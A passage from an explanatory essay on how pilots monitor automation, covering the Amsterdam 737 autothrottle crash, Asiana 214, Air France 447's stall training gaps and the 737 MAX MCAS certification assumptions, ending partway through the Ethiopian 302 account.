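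The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing radio signals reflected from the ground. The left one showed −8 feet, but its computer labelled the value as usable, so no failure warning appeared. The autothrottle used the left altimeter and would have switched to the right one only if the left had registered a fault. It is designed to close the throttles for touchdown below 27 feet, once the flaps are far enough out. It closed them at 2,000 feet, and the mode on both pilots' displays changed to "RETARD". Meanwhile, the autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked, and kept the aircraft on the path to the runway by raising the nose as the speed dropped.

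The autothrottle's dependence on the left radio altimeter dated from the original 737, which gave priority to the captain's instruments. Boeing's manuals for pilots did not mention this dependence, and a pilot reading them would have concluded that a fault on the left did not matter while the right autopilot was flying. The safety pilot remarked on the radio altimeter failure during the approach, and the captain confirmed it, but nobody connected it with the throttles.

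For the first 75 seconds, the crew needed the throttles closed. Air traffic control had lined the aircraft up so close to the runway that it was above the normal descent path and had to lose height and speed at the same time. After the crew extended the last of the flaps, the throttles should have moved forward again to hold 144 knots, but they stayed closed. To detect the fault at that point, the pilots had to notice that the throttles had not moved.

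The aircraft's speed fell below 144 knots at about 750 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, at about 460 feet and 107 knots, the control columns began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. When the captain called out "500 feet" shortly before this, the display that showed him the height also showed a speed of about 125 knots. The box around the speed had been flashing amber for nine seconds when the shaking began. The Dutch Safety Board could not establish why none of the three pilots noticed the falling speed, although it thought distraction had played a part.

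The first officer reacted to the warning within a second by pushing the throttles forward. The captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the throttles back. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots pushed them fully forward, but by then the aircraft had stalled too low to recover. Simulator tests showed that full thrust straight after the warning would have saved the aircraft.

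The crew had performed part of the cross-check. Turkish Airlines required its pilots to abandon a landing in poor visibility if the approach was not stable at 1,000 feet. This approach was unstable: the final flaps were not out, the speed was too high, the thrust was too low and the landing checklist was incomplete. The captain made the 1,000-foot call, the first officer answered "check", and they continued. They did the same at 500 feet, so the two calls alone would have sounded like those of a normal approach.

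### Three pilots and one checklist

A second observer may see what the first one misses, and a third should help further, but only if the observers tend to miss different things.

Suppose that when a fault appears, there is a 5 percent chance that one task is occupying everyone in the cockpit and they all miss it. Otherwise, each pilot independently has a 10 percent chance of missing it. With *n* pilots, the chance that nobody notices is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ. The last column shows the chance calculated from the figure for one pilot if the pilots' lapses are assumed to be unrelated.

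| Pilots watching | Chance that all miss the fault | Expected if lapses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern matches the Amsterdam crash. The captain and first officer spent nine seconds trying to arm the speed brakes, for which the same altimeter fault had produced contradictory lights, and then worked through the landing checklist. Meanwhile, the safety pilot passed on a message that the cabin was ready and then, on the captain's instruction, warned the cabin crew about the landing. As a third pilot, he added little protection because the captain had given him part of the same work.

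Two pilots may also watch the same instruments when nothing distracts them. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, used eye-tracking data from 17 Boeing 737 crews to study both roles together, where most earlier research had followed only the pilot flying. He suggests that in some cases where accident investigators called monitoring "inadequate", both pilots may have been watching the same instruments and neglecting the same others. Telling both of them to monitor harder would not correct this overlap.

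### Earlier faults that pilots had caught

The same aircraft had twice closed its throttles too early in the two days before the crash. The Dutch Safety Board later learned of four similar events on other Boeing 737s. In every case but one, the pilots stepped in and landed safely.

| Place and date (2009) | Autopilots in use | Additional cue | Time until pilots stepped in | Speed below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
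| London, 23 February | Two | Both disconnected | 4 seconds | Not stated |
| Damascus, 24 February | One | None recorded | About 90 seconds | 16 knots |
| Amsterdam, 25 February | One | None recorded | About 100 seconds | 37 knots |
| Sydney, 7 April | Two | Both disconnected | Under 10 seconds | 4 knots at most |
| Amsterdam, 10 April | One | None recorded | 8 seconds | 4 knots at most |
| Calgary, 12 July | None | Pilot felt the throttles move | Under 10 seconds | 4 knots at most |
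| Salzburg, 28 September | Two | Both disconnected | Under 10 seconds | 4 knots at most |

When two autopilots were in use, a disagreement between the altimeters made both disconnect, which is hard to overlook. At Calgary the first officer was flying by hand, with his other hand on the throttles. In the remaining three cases the pilots had to notice the change from the displays. Two of these crews responded slowly, both before Boeing warned airlines about the fault in March 2009, and the third responded quickly, after the warning. Seven events are too few to separate the effect of the warning from that of the cues, but they suggest that crews did well mainly when something besides the mode display alerted them.

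These successes also helped to hide the danger. The crews at London and Damascus did not report what had happened, because the fault could not be reproduced on the ground or did not return on the flight home. According to the flight data, the aircraft's altimeters had given false heights 148 times in 1,143 flights over ten months, or once every 23 flight hours if an average flight took three hours. Pilots had reported only a few. Boeing estimated that in 2008 the whole fleet had 456 such faults without a failure warning in nearly 8 million flight hours, or one every 17,500 hours. The comparison is rough, since this was a single aircraft with a history of altimeter trouble and some of the false heights were outside the range that pilots could see. But at Boeing's rate, a pilot who flew 800 hours a year would expect to encounter the fault once in 22 years.

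Boeing's safety review board had considered the danger in 2004, after two flights the previous year on which the throttles closed at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It concluded that this was not a safety problem because the fault seemed very unlikely close to the ground, and because pilots had enough warnings and indications to step in and land safely. Boeing was therefore relying on the crew's monitoring as a safeguard, and its evidence that the safeguard worked came partly from the absence of reports. It received only two reports of such closures in 2008. The Dutch Safety Board accepted that these were tiny numbers among the 400,000 reports Boeing receives each year, but thought that Boeing should have warned pilots in 2004.

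The official calculations also understated the risk. They divided the number of events by all flight hours, although a false height could close the throttles in this way only during an approach. If the approach takes ten minutes of a three-hour flight, the rate per hour of exposure is 18 times higher. Turkish Airlines had complained to Boeing about the altimeters since 2001, but it treated the faults as a maintenance problem and did not tell its pilots. Technicians replaced antennas, swapped computers and fitted seals against moisture. The altimeter computers usually passed their self-tests, and the left one passed again after the crash.

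The airline's own inspectors had also recorded no concerns about compliance with standard procedures in ten years of carrying out about 62 cockpit audits a year. But when investigators interviewed the airline's 737 pilots, they found that some called out mode changes, as the airline's manual required, while others only verified them silently, citing Boeing's manual. The cockpit recording from the accident contains no mode callouts. Neither a colleague nor an auditor can tell whether a pilot has made a silent check.

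### San Francisco, 2013

Monitoring failed in a similar way four years later, although no sensor was faulty. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 with 291 passengers struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

The pilot flying wanted to descend faster and selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that does not control speed. The NTSB found that neither he, the pilot monitoring, nor a third pilot who was observing noticed the change.

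The pilot monitoring was an instructor, like the captain at Amsterdam, and the investigators listed his inadequate supervision as a contributing factor. They also listed fatigue, nonstandard communication and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. Reading the word HOLD aloud helps little if the pilot does not know that this mode leaves the speed uncontrolled.

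### Training and design as remedies

One reply to this record is that monitoring is a skill airlines had rarely trained properly, as the NTSB argued in 1994. It wanted the FAA to require training in crew cooperation, including simulator practice in challenging a colleague's errors. Since a competent pilot might fly a whole session without an error, the NTSB suggested that the pilot flying make one on purpose to test the other pilot. It acknowledged the objection that deliberate errors make the exercise less realistic and could teach bad habits, but judged the practice worthwhile. However, the proposal concerned errors by people, so a pilot could do well in such a session and still overlook an autothrottle in the wrong mode.

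Turkish Airlines shows that the existence of a course proves little. It had trained its pilots in crew cooperation, including the use of automation, for more than a decade, and the Dutch Safety Board thought it had tried to exceed the industry standard. But its pilots knew beforehand what their regular simulator sessions would contain, so the sessions could not test how they dealt with a surprise. The FAA had warned in 1993 that improvements in attitude after an initial course tend to disappear unless later training reinforces them.

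Much of the guidance after the Amsterdam crash again asked pilots to watch more carefully. In March 2009 Boeing advised crews to monitor speed, attitude and the mode display, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. In December the FAA published material on monitoring during automatic flight, with training scenarios that included false altimeter readings. Turkish Airlines added stall recovery to its regular training and began using flight data to look for unstable approaches at 1,000 feet instead of 500. Boeing's warning may have contributed to the quick responses later in 2009. The Asiana crash happened four years after these measures, although it involved a different airline, aircraft type and mode.

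Changes to the equipment can make safety depend less on a pilot noticing a problem. From 2006, new 737s had software that compared the two altimeters and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. It would not run on about 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, and tests showed that it could not always prevent the throttles from closing. The Dutch Safety Board also recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning and require it if it proved effective. The redesigned cockpit may have made speed harder to check just as pilots came to depend more on that check. The Board cited research showing that pilots could judge speed at a glance from the needle of an old round dial, whereas the moving scale on a modern display takes more time and attention.

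Long after both accidents, researchers were still studying whether better training could close the gap. NASA researchers examined the evidence in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020). A NASA team then studied training in a simulator in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* (Billman, Mumaw and colleagues, 2021). In their approach to monitoring, pilots look at instruments to answer questions about what the aircraft is doing and what it will do next.

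Airlines have become interested in using eye trackers to measure how well pilots monitor their instruments. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cautions that pilots can look at an indication without understanding it, and can be aware of information they haven't looked at directly. The paper recommends also using other measures, such as pilots' own reports and their control movements. An airline that scored crews only on where they looked could give a perfect score to a pilot who read "RETARD" at 2,000 feet but didn't recognize that it was a problem.

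## Training and testing pilots for the older aircraft: Air France 447

A pilot who notices that the automation has stopped working still has to fly the aircraft by hand. Airlines test this ability in simulators, typically twice a year, and many of the exercises date from a time when pilots flew by hand for much of each flight. That gave them constant practice, so the simulator only had to add rare emergencies. Autopilots later took over most of the flying, but the exercises changed much less.

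### What the stall exercise taught

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight angle, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a limit, beyond which the wing stalls and lift drops. A slow aircraft needs a larger angle to stay level, so most stalls begin with a loss of speed. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose until the angle is small again, and the aircraft loses height as it regains speed.

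Airline pilots mostly practised responding to the stall warning, before the aircraft stalled. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, Air France pilots did these exercises in a simulator at about 10,000 feet and knew what was coming. When the warning sounded, they applied full thrust and reduced the angle of attack at the same time, expecting to lose very little height.

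This is a sensible response to flying too slowly near an airport, where the engines have thrust to spare and the ground is close. In cruise the engines have much less thrust in reserve, so the pilot has to give up height to regain speed. It also takes only a small increase in the angle of attack to set off the stall warning, about 1.5 degrees on an A330 at Mach 0.8 (80 percent of the speed of sound). One degree corresponds to a change in speed of about 5 knots near the ground, but about 25 knots in cruise. A pilot who looks only at the speed therefore sees a comfortable margin of about 40 knots, even though a single firm pull on the stick can use it up.

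Pilots could not practise recovering from a full stall in these simulators because manufacturers supplied data only for normal flight conditions. Outside those conditions, the simulators did not behave like the real aircraft.

Pilots did the exercise during their type rating, the course that qualifies them for a particular aircraft. The crew of flight 447 did it while qualifying for the A320, a smaller Airbus. Air France did not repeat the exercise when pilots moved to the A330, or in the regular sessions afterwards. Airbus wrote in its training manual that practising recovery from unusual attitudes was superfluous because the aircraft had automatic protections. In normal operation, the A330's computers keep the angle of attack below the angle at which the wing stalls, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

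### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. About three and a half hours later the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience and had taken his A320 course in 2004. The pilot monitoring had 6,547 hours and had taken the course in 1998.

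Eight minutes after the captain left, at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight-control computers rejected the speed readings and switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a different set of rules for turning stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under alternate law, the computers no longer prevented a stall, although the stall warning still worked. The aircraft also responded differently to sideways stick movements.

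The left display recovered after 29 seconds. Until then, the crew needed only to keep the nose and the thrust near their usual cruise settings. But while correcting a roll, the pilot flying pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet per minute. The BEA thought surprise could explain the first pull but could not establish why he kept pulling.

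By climbing, the pilot was trading speed for height. At 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8, an A330 moves through the air at about 461 knots, or 237 metres per second. If the thrust only balances the drag, *v*²/2 + *gh* stays constant, where *v* is the speed, *h* the height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres) then reduces the speed to √(237² − 2 × 9.81 × 914), or about 196 metres per second (380 knots), a loss of about 80 knots. Flight 447 lost more speed because its thrust was at first too low even for level flight and because drag rises with the angle of attack.

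The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full thrust, as he had learned to do at low altitude, and kept pulling the nose up. The BEA suggested he may have had in mind a pitch of 12.5 degrees, a figure from the procedure for a stall warning during takeoff. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. Meanwhile the stabiliser had started moving from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it remained until the end of the flight.

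The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the stall warning stopped. To prevent false alarms, the system treated angle-of-attack measurements as invalid whenever all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which silenced it. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

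All three pilots had also completed a simulator exercise on lost airspeed in the previous fifteen months. Neither exercise had much in common with what happened to them.

| | In the simulator | On flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed lost | Shortly after takeoff | In cruise at 35,000 feet |
| First sign | A speed that did not fit the pitch and thrust | The autopilot disconnecting |
| Warning messages about the fault | None | Many, but none that named the cause |
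| Stall warning | Expected, at about 10,000 feet | Unexpected, above 37,000 feet |
| Stage of the stall | First warning only | Full stall |

### Earlier incidents and a procedure that crews rarely used

Air France and Airbus set the lost-airspeed exercise near the ground because they considered this the most dangerous phase of flight and because no airline can rehearse every variant of the fault. In the exercise, all three airspeed systems gave the same wrong value, so the computers detected no disagreement and the protections stayed on. Pilots recalled little or no surprise. The exercise therefore tested whether they could carry out the procedure once they had recognised the problem.

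Reports from real flights suggested that crews had difficulty recognizing the situation. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews reported nine cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on its A330s and similar A340s, and the stall warning went off in seven of them. The airline found six more cases in its flight data after the accident. The BEA compared seventeen such events using crews' reports and statements, and found that the crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Some thought it was meant for doubtful readings, and they were sure theirs were wrong. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with the rest of what they saw. The crew of flight 447 behaved like the others in these respects.

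The earlier crews all kept control, and Air France concluded in the autumn of 2008 that these incidents did not immediately affect safety. The crews' record was weak evidence for that conclusion, because even if one such incident in ten led to a loss of control, there would be a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) of no losses of control in nine incidents.

In response to the incidents, the airline began questioning Airbus about the probes and the procedure in September 2008, described the cases in a bulletin to its pilots in November, and decided in April 2009 to replace the probes on the whole fleet. It closed the matter at its safety meeting on 19 May. The first new probes arrived a week later, six days before the accident, and the aircraft that crashed still had the old ones.

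But this work focused on keeping ice from blocking the probes. According to the BEA, Air France, Airbus and the authorities considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and the flights had stayed close to their intended paths. Nobody examined why crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure. This was a quiet failure. Air France pilots completed the lost-airspeed exercise in the 2008–2009 training season, but crews who met the real fault in cruise rarely used the procedure. The airline clerk's manager made the same mistake by continuing to insert arithmetic errors after the computer arrived.

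Official inspections did not reveal the weakness either. At the time of the accident, none of the French authority's in-flight checks had led to a formal notice to Air France. Inspectors made about 80 checks a year, roughly one for every 4,000 flights, and crews knew what the inspectors expected. Yet the airline's own 2006 safety review had described the flying ability of some long-haul and newly trained pilots as weak and found a marked loss of general aeronautical knowledge. Air France restructured its training courses in response, but still did not include the stall exercise in regular sessions.

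For certification, European regulators also assumed that a crew would have basic handling skills and the training needed to follow the manual, but there was no method for verifying that a training programme was adequate. A 2004 evaluation of the A330 found no need for special training in these failures.

### Whether the displays were to blame

Some evidence suggests that the accident had more to do with displays and warnings than with the pilots' skill. The flight-control computers' check for blocked probes worked, but the crew received no message about the result. They saw only the consequences, in a rapid series of messages about other systems. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot which way to steer, disappeared and came back several times. Just before the long stall warning, it returned in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Another alert sounded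 for 34 of the 46 seconds before that warning.

The A330 also lacked cues that older aircraft gave pilots. Each pilot has a small side-stick and cannot easily see what the other is doing with theirs. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot has to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls, but the A330 in alternate law requires no such effort. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack, the one measurement that would have shown the stall directly.

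However, the earlier crews had much the same equipment and did not stall. Some had attended to pitch and thrust before doing anything else. This kind of confusion can also happen in older cockpits. In 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 left the Pitot probe heaters off, and ice blocked the probes. The displayed speed rose during the climb, and the pilots mistook the stall warning for the shaking that can occur when an aircraft flies too fast. They tried to slow down, stalled and crashed. The pilot flying on flight 447 may have made a similar mistake, since he said he had the impression they were going fast and tried to extend the speed brakes.

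French courts have also disagreed about responsibility. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found Airbus and Air France guilty of involuntary manslaughter, called them "solely and entirely responsible", and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. A lower court had acquitted both three years earlier, according to The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case about 2009*. Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and noted that the prosecutors had argued against a conviction. The ruling holds the companies responsible rather than the pilots. It does not settle whether the displays or the training were to blame, because it convicted both Airbus, which designed the cockpit, and Air France, which trained the crew.

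The objection is a convincing reply to the claim that these pilots had lost a skill. Neither copilot's training record shows that he had ever practised flying an airliner by hand at 35,000 feet without reliable airspeed, or recovering one from a full stall. However, better displays would not have made the exercises adequate. The pilots had to rely on the displays partly because nobody had taught them what to do when the displays made no sense.

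### What simulator studies show about fading skills

Long-haul pilots get little practice in flying by hand. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying on flight 447 logged 368 hours, with 18 takeoffs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes each time, he had less than three hours of practice, nearly all of it at low altitude.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how well such pilots' skills hold up. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The autopilot flew in one condition, the pilots flew by hand with guidance from the flight director in another, and they had only the basic instruments in a third. The researchers graded the pilots' performance and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew.

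The pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks: keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks. The difference between manual and mental skills fits research from the 1970s, in which pilots who had stopped flying kept well-learned motor skills but forgot procedures and calculations within months. It also fits Bainbridge's argument that people best recall the knowledge they use often.

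*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that handling skills fade as well. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers, from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Each pilot flew an approach by hand in a simulator, without the flight director, while the researchers measured how far the aircraft strayed from the path to the runway. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

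The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Casner's team counted errors large enough to matter in operation and had no short-haul group for comparison. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations, so they could detect a decline in pilots who were still flying acceptably. But neither study measured the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, and long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways. Both tested routine flying more than recovery from a sudden upset.

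An experiment published in 2013 by Casner, Geven and Williams comes closer to the problem on flight 447. They tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, a wind shear and an engine failure, sometimes presented as in training and sometimes unexpectedly. The pilots mostly responded well to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied more among pilots. Testing pilots on familiar exercises may therefore show only that they know those exercises.

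### New stall training and the 2016 audit

Several accidents prompted regulators and manufacturers to change the stall exercise after 2009. In February of that year, the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning, and 50 people died in the crash. Manufacturers agreed on a common recovery procedure that puts lowering the nose ahead of adding thrust. The FAA adopted the procedure in its 2012 guidance and advised examiners not to judge a recovery by a fixed limit on height loss. The old emphasis on losing little height had given pilots a reason to keep the nose up.

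In November 2013 the FAA went further and required US airlines to train pilots to recover from a full stall, to fly with unreliable airspeed readings, and to fly departures and arrivals by hand. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, partly because most simulators could not yet reproduce a full stall. The FAA set standards for simulators that could in 2016. These changes correct the largest omissions in the old exercises. They do less to prepare pilots for surprise, since pilots soon learn from one another what to expect in the sessions.

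Practice on ordinary flights was harder to regulate. In January 2013, after an analysis of operational data found an increase in handling errors, the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed. Each airline could decide how far to follow this advice. Many had good reasons to prefer the autopilot, which flies more precisely and leaves the crew free to watch for other traffic.

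Three years later the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation examined the results in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* and concluded that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA also had no adequate process for assessing their manual flying or their monitoring of the automation, and had not ensured that airlines' training gave enough attention to manual flying. The audit shows that the FAA could not have told whether its advice was working, but it does not show that pilots' skills had declined. The inspector general recommended standards for deciding whether pilots get enough opportunity to develop and maintain these skills. In 2022 the FAA published fuller, voluntary guidance for airlines on manual flying.

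## Assuming that pilots respond in seconds: the Boeing 737 MAX

Long before an airline flies an aircraft, the manufacturer's engineers assess how dangerous a fault would be, often assuming that the crew will notice and correct it within a few seconds. Boeing assumed this for the 737 MAX, and the FAA accepted the assumption. One MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft.

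The assumption about response time was carried over from the 1960s, as was the practice of judging each new 737 mainly as an amendment to an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967.

### An amendment to a 1967 design

An entirely new airliner has to meet the safety rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. Under the changed-product rule, the manufacturer of a new version of an approved aircraft has to examine only the changes and the areas they affect, and can sometimes use older editions of the rules. This saves a lot of work, and reassessing a part that has flown safely for decades usually gains little. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

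After the crashes, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators to review the certification of the MAX's flight controls. This panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule, which worked well for separate changes. But its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), shows how the rule could miss a connection between two systems. The MAX has two sensors that measure the angle of attack. Boeing had not changed them since the previous version, the 737 NG, and none of its other changes affected them, so the rule did not require a new assessment. However, a new function moved the tail in response to their readings, which made a false reading much more dangerous. The panel wanted future reviews to include areas *affecting* a change as well as areas affected by it.

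The FAA asked whether the many small differences from the 737 NG might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that earlier amendments offered no precedent for such an analysis and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

The MAX could also have been an early test of section 25.1302, the rule on crew error that followed the 1996 review. The certification record listed the rule as applying to the whole aircraft, but the FAA and Boeing applied it only in part. Boeing did not identify the new function as subject to the rule, and nobody designed tests of how pilots would cope with it.

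### How MCAS gained authority

The new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was software in the flight control computer. The MAX had larger engines than the 737 NG, and at high angles of attack they tended to push the nose up further. MCAS compensated by turning the stabiliser to lower the nose. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

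Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which test pilots have to fly for certification but airline pilots almost never do. It could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, and it acted only if g-forces were also high. Flight tests then showed unacceptable handling near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016. Boeing dropped the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall does not produce high g-forces, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the tail has less effect at low speed. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that 2.5 degrees was much more than the original safety assessment had specified.

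MCAS now depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing had built it into the speed trim system, an older function that ran on a single channel and did not compare sensors. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already used a version, but that version used two sensors.

JATR found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS software version later than the one written for high speeds. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to revise the analysis. It did have pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after the March 2016 change, and it kept the same hazard rating.

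### How the hazard rating allowed a single sensor

Engineers rate a failure by its likely effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, possibly some deaths | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
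| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem because the trim wheel was turning, the nose was dropping or the control column had become heavy. They could keep the aircraft level with the column alone, and they would immediately use the electric trim switches on the column to remove the extra force. If the stabiliser kept moving, they would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser. Boeing already had an emergency checklist for this, and pilots had to know its main steps by heart. They would hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, cut off the stabiliser's electric trim with two switches, and then turn the trim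 wheel by hand.

A single sensor was acceptable because a trained crew could apparently deal with the fault. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out using a single sensor. For conditions just outside normal flight, Boeing rated the fault "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. But Boeing also factored in a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the probability of the system itself failing only had to be no more than one in 10,000. JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was intended for selecting test flights.

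The expected response time also came from flight testing. FAA guidance told test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising a fault before they acted, and often allowed one second for recognition. The delay kept test pilots who knew a fault was coming from reacting unrealistically fast. Manufacturers then apparently used the same four seconds to predict how long an airline pilot would need. The panel traced the three seconds to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and found no study to support the figure. The 2013 experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the fault. Yet manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

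MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The higher limit made the pilot's response time far more important, because MCAS could keep moving the stabiliser for longer.

| Time until the pilot stops the movement | Movement with the 0.6° limit | Movement with the 2.5° limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.1° |
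| 8 seconds | 0.6° | 2.2° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped by itself after about two seconds, so a slow pilot would have faced the same disturbance as a fast one. The new limit let MCAS run for longer, and the disturbance more than doubled if the pilot took ten seconds to respond instead of four. With the flaps up, the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser at only 0.2 degrees per second, so reversing a full activation took 12.5 seconds.

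The other premise was that an MCAS fault would resemble the runaway that the checklist was written for. On earlier Boeings, pulling the column against a nose-down runaway also stopped the stabiliser. Boeing had to disable this protection for MCAS, which was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling. Satcom Guru's *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019) points out that a MAX pilot had to use the trim switches as well within the same three seconds. Boeing had also reasoned about continuous movement, whereas MCAS paused after the pilot trimmed and started again five seconds later.

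Boeing checked the rating in a simulator, but its engineers moved the stabiliser without simulating a cause. The test pilots therefore did not experience the stall warning or the conflicting speed and altitude displays that a false angle-of-attack reading would also have produced. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests included MCAS running to its maximum authority. But according to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated activations, because the lower rating did not require it. Those tests might have shown that the rating was wrong.

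### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off for Jakarta in a MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on the left side. The sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair and read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook throughout the flight, falsely warning of a stall. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back several times before the captain cut off the electric trim. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. According to ThePrint, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed.

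After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing speed and altitude readings. But the aircraft's log had no entry for the continuous stall warning or the runaway stabiliser checklist, according to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. As with the false heights before the Amsterdam crash, one crew recovered successfully but the next had too little information.

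That crew flew the same aircraft the next morning as flight 610. They had the same false stall warning and asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. When MCAS pushed the nose down, they trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps, which disabled MCAS for almost two minutes, but retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The captain countered it each time until he handed over to the first officer, who used the trim switches more briefly and did not fully reverse the last few activations. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

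Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it expected the crew to restore the trim every time. But if a crew has a 95 percent chance of fully reversing each activation, it has only a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of reversing twenty in a row.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. MCAS ran for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the trim change it made. He countered the next activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then cut off the electric trim, as the FAA had instructed MAX crews to do after the Lion Air crash.

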